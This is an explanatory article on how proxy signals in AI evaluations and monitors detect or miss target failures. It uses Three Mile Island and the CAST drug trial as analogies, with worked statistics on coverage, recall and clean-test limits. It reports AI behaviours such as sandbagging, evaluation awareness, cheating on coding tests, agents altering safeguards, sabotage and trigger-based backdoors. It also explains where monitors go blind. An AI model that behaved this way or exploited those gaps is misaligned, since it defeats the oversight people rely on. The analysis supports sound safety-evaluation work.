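# Proxy signals in AI evaluation and monitoring: when they detect the failures they target and when they miss them

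## What a proxy signal is and where AI checks take their measurements

In AI evaluation and monitoring, a proxy signal is an observable quantity that people measure in place of the failure they want to detect. Developers and outside testers check AI models for failures such as sabotage, deception or cheating on a task, but they can rarely observe the failure itself. Instead, they examine something easier to observe, such as the model's answers to test questions or its written reasoning, and infer whether the failure is present. An evaluation is a test run under conditions the tester sets, usually before a model's release. A monitor is a system that checks a model's activity during training or use and flags suspected failures. Either can miss a failure that is present. Instruments in other fields have the same weakness, and a nuclear accident in 1979 is an unusually well-documented example.

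### The relief valve light at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor's cooling water heated up and expanded, and the rising pressure opened a relief valve to let out steam and water, as designed. Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out because the electric power that opened the valve had gone off, and the operators thought this meant the valve had shut. Water drained through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. The system lost about 32,000 gallons, over a third of its capacity, in the first 100 minutes, and the top of the reactor core was later uncovered and overheated. If the operators had known the valve was open, they could have closed a backup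 valve and kept the accident minor.

*Your lying virtual eyes*, a blog essay on how operators deal with faulty sensors, reports that the plant installed the light after the same valve had stuck open during start-up testing. But the light's circuit ran to the solenoid, the electromagnet that works the valve, so the light being on meant only that the solenoid had power.

The target failure is the condition an instrument is meant to detect, in this case a valve that stays open when it should close. The proxy signal was the light. The measurement point is where the instrument takes its reading, here the power supply to the solenoid. A trace is a difference that a failure makes to the signal at a given measurement point. The stuck valve left no trace at the solenoid because the power was off whether the valve had closed or jammed. The light was dark either way, so operators could not tell the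 two conditions apart by looking at it. The same light would have worked well for detecting a failure of the controls to cut the power, so a proxy signal is good or bad only for a particular target failure.

The stuck valve did affect other readings. Hot water and steam ran down the drain pipe below it, where the recorded temperature reached 285°F. One of the plant's emergency procedures listed 200°F as the sign of an open valve. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) called for every operating reactor's control room to show relief valve position, either by reading the position directly or by detecting flow. The power industry's research institute, EPRI, evaluated acoustic sensors, which work much like microphones and attach to the outside of the valve or the pipe nearby. The noise they measure is still a proxy, but it changes when a valve sticks open, because steam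 rushing through is far louder than the background noise around a tightly shut valve.

### What counts as a failure in an AI model

The failures that AI checks target differ in how directly they can be observed. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) sorts the properties that a monitor may have to predict into outcome, process and influence. Outcome properties concern what the model produces, such as whether it cheated on a coding task. Process properties concern the steps the model took or the topics it reasoned about. Influence properties concern why it gave a certain answer.

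Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, is a failure of influence. The wrong answers are harmless in themselves, and an incapable model would give similar ones. They are a failure because of the model's reason for giving them, which the answers do not reveal.

Testers can sometimes design a task so that the proxy signal reliably indicates the failure. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), a study of a text-diffusion relative of Google's Gemma models, describes giving the model a coding task that is impossible to solve. The proxy signal is a pass on the automated tests, which the model can get only by subverting them. In ordinary use, nobody knows in advance which tasks are impossible, and a pass usually means that the code works.

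### Measurement points for an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a command line or a web browser. A transcript is the record of one run, including the instructions, reasoning, actions and tool results. Most checks on agents take measurements at one or more of six places.

Evaluations before release usually rely on a model's answers to test prompts. These answers show directly what the model did with a given input on a given occasion, but evaluators have to infer what it would do with other inputs or under real conditions. Test prompts are convenient because the tester chooses the question, often knows the right answer, can repeat the test on the next model, and finishes before any customer is exposed to harm. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards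 institute NIST, lists the drawbacks. Controlled tests leave out much of the variety of real use, and a model can respond differently to the same input on two occasions. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, which is called evaluation awareness, and this raises the suspicion that they behave differently outside tests.

The final output is what the user receives, such as an essay, a diagnosis or a finished program. Every run produces one, and anyone who can use the system can read it without access to the model's internals. For a failure of outcome, the output may be almost the same thing as the failure, as when a chatbot prints instructions it should have withheld. The output is much less useful for detecting failures of process or influence, since a correct program looks the same whether the agent wrote it or copied it from a file it had no permission to open.

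The chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before or between its actions. A monitor, often a second language model, can search it for plans and motives that the output does not contain, sometimes before the model acts. OpenAI uses such monitoring as one layer of defence, alongside behavioural testing and automated code review, and considers its models' reasoning generally easy to monitor at present. The monitor reads the text directly, but any link between that text and the computation behind the answer is inferred. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) isolates this measurement point by giving a monitor the reasoning and some context about the task but withholding the final answer. In one test, the monitor predicts whether the model will admit that information is missing or will mislead the user, and a separate grader reads the answer and supplies the correct label.

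Actions and tool results are the commands an agent issues and the responses it gets back. Software logs them anyway, and they matter most when the failure is something the agent does, such as deleting records or changing permissions. Of the measurements here, these most closely resemble the relief valve's indicator light. A log entry for a delete command records the command, not whether the file is gone or copies remain. A tool's report of success is also only an indicator of the system's state. *Your lying virtual eyes* discusses safety researcher Richard Cook's point, which applies to all software operations, that people never see the system itself, only representations of its state on a screen. Determining intent requires a further inference, because an agent may delete a file through sabotage, by mistake or on instructions.

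Activations are the numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers to score some property, such as whether the model is saying something it represents as false. The network computes the activations anyway, so running a probe takes little extra compute, and the probe does not rely on what the model writes. The score reflects a statistical association with the probe's training examples, so its meaning on new material has to be inferred. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. Rao and colleagues count the lack of direct visibility into models among the main gaps in monitoring.

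Finally, a developer can review a sample of logs, which record real use rather than artificial tests. The reviewer can limit the work by limiting the sample size, but must infer from the sample what happened in the remaining cases. Logs can also have gaps that sampling cannot fix. Rao and colleagues report that activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent, and that some employees use AI services through personal accounts, so their employer has no record of that use.

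An alignment audit, a pre-release investigation that searches for unwanted behaviour in a model, can combine several of these measurement points. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to find the hidden objective of a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw in order to test detection methods. All the teams were looking for the same objective, but success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed.

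### Counting detections and misses

To see how the usual measures relate to each other, suppose a company's agents produce 200,000 transcripts in a month, 200 of which contain the target failure, and a monitor reads a random half of all the transcripts.

| | Failures | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| Read, not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Not read | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
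| All transcripts | 200 | 199,800 | 200,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that contain the failure, here 0.1%. Coverage is the share of activity that the monitor examines, here 50%. Recall is the share of failures that the monitor detects, here 80 of 200, or 40%. The miss rate is one minus recall, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. Among the transcripts it read, that is 999 of 99,900, or 1%.

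The monitor caught 80 of the 100 failures in the transcripts it read, and a developer testing it on a prepared set of transcripts would measure a recall of 80%. In this deployment, it catches 40% of all 200 failures, because the other 100 were in transcripts it was not given.

The probability that an alert marks a real failure depends on the base rate of failures. Even with a false positive rate of 1%, investigators open about twelve harmless transcripts for every real failure, because harmless transcripts far outnumber failures. If failures were ten times rarer and the monitor performed equally well, investigators would find 8 real failures and roughly 1,000 false alarms. Raising the alert threshold would reduce their work but usually lower recall.

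In practice, a developer knows the total of the top row and little else. The trade publication IT Brief Australia reported on a monitor that OpenAI runs over its internal coding agents, which can inspect and sometimes try to alter the company's own safeguards. In five months the monitor covered tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate internal testing. Even if the total was only 20 million runs, that is one alert in 20,000, so the false positive rate at that level must be very low. Recall can't be calculated without knowing how many failures are among the millions of unflagged runs. No real conversation triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. This could mean that no such case occurred or that the monitor could not recognise one.

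### Three reasons for a miss

A failure can leave no trace at the measurement point, as with the relief valve light. Bürger and colleagues found something close to this in written reasoning. They gave language models difficult medical cases and compared how often a model reached the correct diagnosis with and without a given fact about the patient. Suppose a model is right in 50 runs out of 100 when the prompt includes the patient's sex and in 40 out of 100 when it does not. That fact then accounts for at least 10 of the 50 correct answers, or 20%, provided that including it doesn't make the model's other routes to the answer work more often. By this method, the patient's sex swayed at least 19% of the correct answers that the model could not have reached without written reasoning. The reasoning almost never mentioned that influence, so a monitor would usually have had no statement to find,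 though the wording may have shifted subtly. The comparison requires many runs and cannot identify which individual answers the patient's sex swayed.

A failure can also leave a trace that nobody reads. At Three Mile Island, two valves on the emergency water lines were closed when they should have been open, and two lights on the panel correctly showed this. A yellow maintenance tag hung over one of the lights, and the operator did not notice the other. It took about eight minutes for someone to find the closed valves, though the delay had no significant effect on the accident. The 100 failures in the unread half of the table are misses of this sort, so catching any of them would have required a larger sample rather than a more perceptive monitor.

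Someone can also read the trace and misinterpret it. The shift supervisor at Three Mile Island knew that the drain pipe was hot, but he attributed this to heat left over from when the valve had opened briefly, as it was meant to. The crew were also used to high readings because a valve had been leaking slightly for some time. The pipe normally stood at around 198°F, just under the level that signalled an open valve, so a harmless condition had been producing nearly the same signal as the dangerous one. An AI monitor makes the same mistake when it classifies an agent's plan to edit a test file as routine debugging.

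The 20 failures that the monitor in the table read but did not flag could be of this last sort, or they could have left no trace in the transcript. The counts would be the same either way. A better monitor or a lower threshold can catch a trace that this monitor misread, but if there is no trace, the developer has to measure somewhere other than the transcript.

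## When a proxy signal can reveal a failure

For a monitor to catch a failure, four things have to happen. The monitor has to receive the run, the failure has to leave a trace in what the monitor reads, the detector has to flag that trace, and whoever reviews the flag has to keep it. The chance of detection is the product of four probabilities:

P(found) = P(covered) × P(trace | covered) × P(flagged | covered, trace) × P(kept | covered, trace, flagged)

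The vertical bar means "given that", so every factor after coverage is a share of the failures that have got through the earlier steps.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 of a developer's one million agent runs contain the target failure. The monitor reads a random half of the runs, which include about 50 of the failures. About 30 of those (60%) leave a trace in the transcript. The detector flags 27 of the 30 (90%), and reviewers confirm 80% of the 27. The whole process finds only about 22 of the 100 failures, even though the detector flags 90% of the visible failures it receives.

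| Change to the system | Failures found |
|---|---|
| None | 21.6 |
| Detector flags every trace | 24 |
| Reviewers keep every true flag | 27 |
| Every failure leaves a trace | 36 |
| Monitor reads every run | 43.2 |

A perfect detector would find only two more failures, because the current one already flags nine traces in ten. Reading every run would double the number found. Raising any step's rate to 100% divides the total found by that step's current rate, so perfecting the step with the lowest rate gives the biggest gain.

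With a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor flags about 5,000 of the roughly 500,000 harmless runs it reads, alongside the 27 true flags. Reviewers see about 185 false alarms for every real failure. If they wrongly kept 1% of the false alarms, those 50 or so would outnumber the 22 real cases. Full coverage would also double the false alarms.

Review can be the bottleneck in a real system. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, collects figures that Anthropic published about its internal agents. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Automated filters and AI-written summaries narrow the flags first, so a true flag may well have a far better chance of reaching a person than the 1 in 2,000 that random selection would give. But Anthropic acknowledges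 that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human review steps, so outsiders cannot estimate how often review catches a real failure that the monitors flagged.

### When separate estimates mislead

The formula holds whenever each factor is a share of the failures that reached that step. Developers usually have other figures, such as coverage from the logs and a detector score from a prepared test set, and multiplying these can give a badly wrong answer.

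Coverage is the simplest case. A monitor that reads half of all runs can be expected to receive half of all failures only if the choice of runs is unrelated to where failures happen. Suppose it reads everything on a company's main platform, which carries half the runs, but 90 of the 100 failures happen elsewhere. The monitor then receives 10 failures instead of 50, and the system finds about 4 instead of 22. This affects how to interpret the companies' own figures. Pistillo and colleagues point out that Anthropic's near-complete coverage applies to its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI's to "most" deployment settings.

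Detectors and reviewers also tend to find the same cases easy. Suppose half the failures that leave a trace are blatant and half are subtle, and that the detector and the reviewers each recognise 90% of the blatant ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each then recognises 50% overall, and multiplying those rates suggests that both will recognise 25% of failures. In fact, both recognise 81% of the blatant failures and 1% of the subtle ones, or 41% overall. The 25% estimate also hides how rarely both recognise a subtle failure.

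A backup monitor catches fewer additional failures when it tends to miss the same ones as the first monitor. If each monitor misses 20% of failures, both miss 4% when their misses are independent, but 20% when they miss exactly the same failures.

A developer also cannot work out the missing factors by studying the failures it caught. In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove that for any filter that passes some items on for review and drops the rest, labels on the selected items, however many, cannot establish any useful upper limit on what the filter dropped. If two companies have identical flagged runs, but one has no failures among its unflagged runs and the other has thousands, their investigators see the same evidence until somebody opens an unflagged run.

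Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the whole chain at once. Testers would plant known flaws, such as a backdoored code change, throughout the agents' activity and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security does something similar when it adds fake images of weapons to screeners' X-ray feeds. This kind of test accounts for the overlap between stages without a separate model of it, but only for flaws like the planted ones. It probably also overstates detection, since people and models behave differently when they suspect a test. Apollo has run such tests on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. As of November 2026, no company had published one for its human reviewers.

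### The limit on any detector

Better engineering can improve the detector's factor only up to a point. Suppose a monitor gives each run it reads a suspicion score with three possible values, and harmless runs and failures produce those values at different rates:

| Score | Harmless runs | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 40% |
| Medium | 9% | 20% |
| High | 1% | 40% |

A developer who flags only high scores gets 40% recall with a 1% false positive rate. Flagging medium scores too raises recall to 60% and the false positive rate to 10%. Recall exceeds the false positive rate by 39 percentage points under the stricter rule and by 50 under the looser one, which is the largest gap any rule based on this score can achieve.

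That maximum is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Write P₁ for the distribution of the signal when the failure is present and P₀ for its distribution when the failure is absent. A detector amounts to a set A of signal values that trigger a flag. Among the runs it reads, its recall is P₁(A) and its false positive rate is P₀(A). The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between P₁(A) and P₀(A) that any set A can produce, so

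recall − false positive rate ≤ TV

for every detector. One that flags partly at random is a weighted average of fixed rules, and an average cannot exceed the best of them. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) gives the same inequality for detectors of AI-generated images. It is only a ceiling, and a strict false positive rate may leave a detector well below it: at 1% in the example, the inequality permits 51% recall and the best available is 40%.

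The distance also determines the lowest possible error rate. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) shows that when a tester sees safe and unsafe cases equally often, the best test has an error rate of (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the distance. The error rate is 25% at a distance of 0.5 and 50%, the same as random guessing, at a distance of zero.

No score computed from a signal can separate two conditions better than the signal itself, however sophisticated the analysis. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory that *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) applies to models that rank stocks. For example, if a monitor receives only a summary of each transcript, a larger model reading the same summary cannot recover a difference that the summary left out, though a model reading the full transcript might.

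More observations can help if the failure affects all of them. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows this for human and machine writing. If the total variation distance between the two distributions is δ for one sample, it is at least 1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2) for n independent samples. When δ is 0.1, a single sample is close to useless, but 600 samples raise the distance to at least 0.90. In the same way, a tester could expose a model's persistent bias by running it many times. The tester can't do this with a model that commits sabotage only once, because that gives only one sample. More samples also don't help if δ is zero.

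Srivastava studies a case in which extra observations help slowly: an unsafe model that answers exactly as a safe one would except on rare trigger inputs. If one test prompt in 10,000 is a trigger, the distance between the two models' answers to 1,000 random prompts is at most about 0.095. A tester who accepts a 1% false positive rate can then catch such a model at most about 10.5% of the time. (How much confidence a clean test result does justify is the next section's subject.)

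Often only some failures are invisible. Suppose a share q of failures produces signals with exactly the same distribution as harmless runs, while the rest are as conspicuous as possible. The detector flags the invisible ones only as often as it flags harmless runs, so

recall ≤ (1 − q) + q × false positive rate

In the worked example, 40% of the failures left no trace, so q is 0.4. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector reading those transcripts can have a recall of at most 60.4%. To reach 90% recall, it would have to flag 75% of all harmless runs. The 0.4 percentage points above 60% are luck, because the detector flags a few invisible failures for the same reasons that it flags harmless runs. A reviewer who opens one of them finds nothing in the transcript to confirm the failure.

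### High correlation with a missed type

Developers often justify a proxy by showing that it correlates well with the target failure. Suppose testers label 10,000 runs and find 1,000 failures: 980 attempts to cheat on coding tests and 20 acts of deliberate sabotage. A monitor flags all 980 cheating runs, none of the 20 sabotage runs, and 90 of the 9,000 harmless runs.

The monitor's overall recall is 98%, and the correlation between its flags and failures is 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But its recall for sabotage is zero. Catching all 20 sabotage runs as well would raise the correlation only to 0.95, because each type of failure counts in proportion to how common it is, regardless of the harm it does. Reporting recall separately for each type would reveal the gap, but only if the testers had included sabotage in the labelled set.

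The Fermat test for prime numbers is an example of a proxy signal whose misses are all known. To test a number n, you pick a smaller number a and check whether aⁿ leaves remainder a when divided by n. Primes pass for every a, and most composite numbers fail for at least one. A rare kind of composite, called a Carmichael number, also passes for every a, so repeating the test never reveals it. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Below one million there are 921,500 composite numbers and only 43 Carmichael numbers, so the test, run with every possible a, detects more than 99.99% of composites in that range.

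*Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, uses the Fermat test as an analogy for sensor tampering. A search for a number that passes the test and also has a property rare among primes but common among composites may well turn up a Carmichael number. A miss rate measured on random cases is therefore a poor guide to how often the test fails on cases that a search has selected for passing. The same problem arises with AI systems optimised against a proxy.

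The analogy also shows how the signal differs from the detector. The number 561 contains all the information needed to show that it is composite, and better tests do so easily, but mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they had those tests. Likewise, a detector can fall well short of the total variation limit just because nobody has found a practical way to read the trace.

Adding proxies gives less protection than it seems to if one event can corrupt them all. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents datasets in which several measurements are sometimes all positive even though the outcome they measure has not occurred. In the harder part of one training set, the measurements were all positive and correct in 40% of cases, and all positive and wrong in 10%, so anyone who relied on all-positive measurements there would have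 been wrong one time in five. The researchers chose those proportions, so they are not an estimate of how often tampering happens.

A correlation can come entirely from mixing different groups. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026) asks when a company can release a change to an AI product because it scored well on an automated evaluation, without a live trial on users. He constructs two classes of changes. Within each class, the evaluation score has no relationship to the result for users, but pooling the classes produces a squared correlation of 0.81. This can happen when one class has higher averages on both measures. The score can then be used to tell which class a change belongs to, but not which changes within that class are good.

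### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent premature ventricular beats, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, had a higher risk of sudden death. Several drugs reduced these beats. It seemed reasonable that the drugs would also save lives, but no one had shown that they did. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began enrolling patients in 1987 to find out.

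*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, describes a trial in patients who had a weakened heart and at least six premature beats an hour on a portable heart recording of 18 hours or more. All of them first took one of three drugs, encainide, flecainide or moricizine, while doctors monitored the proxy. Patients could continue only if their premature beats fell by at least 80% and their short runs of rapid beats fell by at least 90%. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew which.

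According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), a drug had suppressed the arrhythmia in 1,727 (75%) of the 2,309 patients who started this first phase. So the drugs had already succeeded on the proxy in every patient who entered the comparison. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking the matching placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial.

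Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The death rates were therefore 8.3% and 3.5%, or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to control, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Fainting, heart failure and other non-fatal problems were about equally common in both groups, so monitoring those as well would not have revealed the danger. The investigators continued with moricizine in a second trial, which they also stopped early because of excess deaths and cardiac arrests.

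Patients with more premature beats did die more often, so the beats were useful for identifying people at high risk. But that correlation could not show what would happen to those people when a drug removed the beats, which required a comparison that counted deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have stretched CAST's result to many other heart conditions, although the trial enrolled only a narrow, high-risk group of heart attack survivors.

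### Prentice's criterion

Medical statisticians call a measure that stands in for the outcome of interest a surrogate endpoint. Four months before the first CAST report, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a strict definition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989). Under his definition, a measure is a surrogate only if testing it for "no difference between the treatments" is also a valid test for "no difference" in the true outcome.

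To make this checkable, he proposed two main conditions. The surrogate must carry information about the outcome. And once the surrogate's history is known, the treatment must add nothing further:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

The treatment may affect the outcome only through the surrogate, so if the surrogate doesn't change, the outcome can't either. (Prentice wrote this in terms of the rate of events at each moment, but the idea is the same.) A further requirement rules out treatments that shift the surrogate in ways that exactly cancel out, leaving the average risk unchanged.

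The equation did not hold in CAST. If the drugs had affected survival only by reducing premature beats, and fewer premature beats always meant less risk, deaths should have fallen. Instead they rose, so the drugs must also have done harm by another route, which the investigators could not identify.

The criterion ties a surrogate to particular treatments. Prentice noted that blood pressure might be a suitable surrogate for comparing two blood pressure drugs but is unlikely to be one for comparing cholesterol drugs. Similarly, a monitor that works for one AI model may not work for its successor. Suppose a developer retrains a model and the number of failures the monitor correctly flags drops from 80 to 40. If recall is still 80%, failures have fallen from 100 to 50. But if retraining has made failures harder to recognise and recall is now 40%, there are still 100 failures. The developer would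 have to show that runs with the same monitor reading are equally likely to contain a failure before and after retraining.

Small changes in a proxy's accuracy can reverse a conclusion. Schultzberg works through a case in which an AI judge passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones. A new version of the product raises the true share of good answers by 2 percentage points, to 65%. If the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good answers, the measured share falls by 0.25 points, and testing on more questions makes that estimate more precise without correcting it.

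### Objections to the criterion

Few measures can meet a standard this strict. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that would, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the requirement very high and probably unrealistic, because the surrogate has to account for the treatment's whole effect. Even a good surrogate usually captures only part of it. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) add that the conditions are hard to verify and match Prentice's definition exactly only when the endpoints are binary (each either happens or does not).

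Other critics object that a measure can pass and still mislead. The equation describes a statistical pattern, which a patient's general health or anything else that affects both the surrogate and the outcome can distort. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value is not the same as fixing that value by experiment. In CAST, the treatment improved the surrogate, and a better surrogate went with a better outcome, yet the treatment made the outcome worse. Statisticians now call this the "surrogate paradox". According to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, the standard ways of validating a surrogate cannot fully rule it out.

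Schultzberg proves that Prentice's condition can hold exactly within every trial even when an improvement in the surrogate gives no indication of whether the outcome will improve in the next one. For example, the outcome might depend only on the surrogate in each trial, but a higher surrogate value might be good in half the trials and bad in the other half. To learn whether the surrogate predicts benefit, researchers need many trials that measured both, so they can check whether larger gains in the surrogate went with larger gains in the outcome. Schultzberg tried this on 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy, with an AI judge's score of how informative each headline was as the surrogate and clicks as the outcome. After correction for measurement noise, changes in the score explained about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. The judge had scored the headlines consistently,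 so the weak relationship was mainly due to informativeness being a poor stand-in for clicks, rather than to noise.

Past trials help only if the next one resembles them. Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025), in *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, start from a study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, then estimate how likely the paradox is in a new study that measures only the surrogate. They let the relationship between surrogate and outcome differ in the new study by a controlled amount, but someone still has to judge how much difference is plausible. A cheap substitute for an experiment would be most useful for truly novel treatments, but *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), which examines AI-generated responses as a surrogate for those of human participants, concludes that nobody can verify such a surrogate for these treatments.

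## What a clean test result shows about rare failures

If a developer runs n tests before release and sees no failures, the result limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be. It does not show that the rate is zero, because a model that fails rarely will usually pass every test in a limited set. The basic calculation of the limit assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, and that the grader recognises every failure.

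### The rule of three

If a model fails on each run with probability p, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, written mainly for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Surgeons need it because a technique can look safe when nothing has gone wrong in a short series of operations.

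After 3,000 clean tests, the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 runs. If customers run the model 100 million times a day, it could still fail up to 100,000 times a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 300 million clean tests, the number of runs customers make in three days.

| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 tests are all clean | Failures a day at 100 million runs |
|---|---|---|
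| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.7% | 100 |

A model with 300 clean tests has a limit ten times higher than a model with 3,000, even if the two are equally safe, so the limit is not an estimate of the failure rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such limits as cautious inputs to later decisions can backfire. They recommend a Bayesian calculation that starts from what else is known about the rate. If nothing else is known, the result depends on how the analyst represents that ignorance. After 3,000 clean tests, two standard choices give average estimates of about 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 6,000.

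If a grader misses some failures, clean tests set a higher upper limit on the failure rate. With a grader that detects 80% of failures, 3,000 clean tests put that limit at 1 failure in 800 runs. If the failure leaves no trace in the grader's input, no number of clean tests can set a limit.

### Testing until the result is clean

The rule of three applies to a single batch of tests whose size the developer fixed in advance. But in practice, developers test, fix what they find and test again. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and none of the fixes works. Each batch of 3,000 tests has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance of at least one clean batch in ten is 40%. A developer who stops at the first clean batch would wrongly conclude that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

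*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on the probability that the next run contains a type of failure that testing has not yet found. The limit applies to new types because developers can fix known ones or plan for them. It stays valid however often the developer checks it.

The method works like a series of bets. To test whether this probability could be as high as u, a bettor starts with a stake of 1 and bets before each run that no new type of failure will appear. In the simplest version, a run without a new type multiplies the stake by 1 + u, and a run with one multiplies it by u. If the true probability is u or higher, the stake does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. So if the stake reaches 20 at any point, the developer can rule out a probability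 of u or higher with 95% confidence.

After n clean runs, the stake is (1 + u)ⁿ, which reaches 20 when u is about 3/n, matching the rule of three. The full method gives a higher limit because it spreads the stake over many bet sizes and starting times. It needs different starting times because the probability of finding a new type falls as testing discovers more types.

On records of real coding-agent sessions, the method gave tighter limits than a standard estimator of unseen types, even when that estimator made no allowance for repeated checking. But someone still has to decide what counts as a new type of failure, and two people who decide differently will get different limits from the same runs.

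### How strong the evidence is

Developers often want to show that a new model fails less often than an old one. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how well a test with no failures distinguishes a given failure rate from half that rate. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A clean result on all of them is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, and when the comparison is between 1 in 100,000 and half that rate, it is almost no evidence of an improvement. After auditing eight test suites, Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

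Kaur also finds that a clean result is stronger evidence of a failure rate below 1% than a single observed failure is. Both results suggest a lower rate, because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts.

A test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence than a larger test. Kaur gives a hypothetical procedure that draws out harmful behaviour 90% of the time if a model is unsafe and 10% of the time if its risk is acceptable. One clean result is therefore nine times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. If the unsafe model fails on 0.1% of ordinary prompts and the acceptable one on 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts, all without a failure, to provide equally strong evidence. But testers rarely know how often their procedure would succeed against an unsafe model. They can measure this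 on model organisms, though a real unsafe model may be harder to expose.

### Tests that share a scenario

Ten rewordings of one request tell a tester less than ten unrelated requests, because a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too. Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of tests per scenario and ρ is the correlation between results within a scenario. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to a clean result. Suppose the 3,000 tests are ten variants each of 300 scenarios:

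| Correlation within a scenario | Effective number of tests | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 545 | 1 in 182 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

At 100 million runs a day, the limit in the last row allows up to a million failures a day. The developer can't tell from the clean result which row applies, because estimating the correlation requires some failures. The estimate has to come from other tests, such as running the same prompts on a weaker model.

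Removing duplicates solves only part of the problem, because a text comparison keeps two requests for the same thing if their wording differs enough. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), for example, pooled two benchmarks and deleted prompts with nearly identical wording, which left 491 prompts from AdvBench.

Published zeros can be hard to interpret for the same reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic's counted challenge tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google's Gemini report allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the challenge. None of these counts can serve directly as n in the rule of three. A "0%" reported without the number of tests is even less informative, since it could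 mean no failures in 20 tests or, after rounding, 4 in 1,000. The paper used the earliest suitable document from each developer, so it can't show how common such reporting is.

### One answer per prompt

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. If a prompt produces a harmful answer 2% of the time, a single test will miss the problem 98% of the time, but 100 samples have an 87% chance of including at least one harmful answer.

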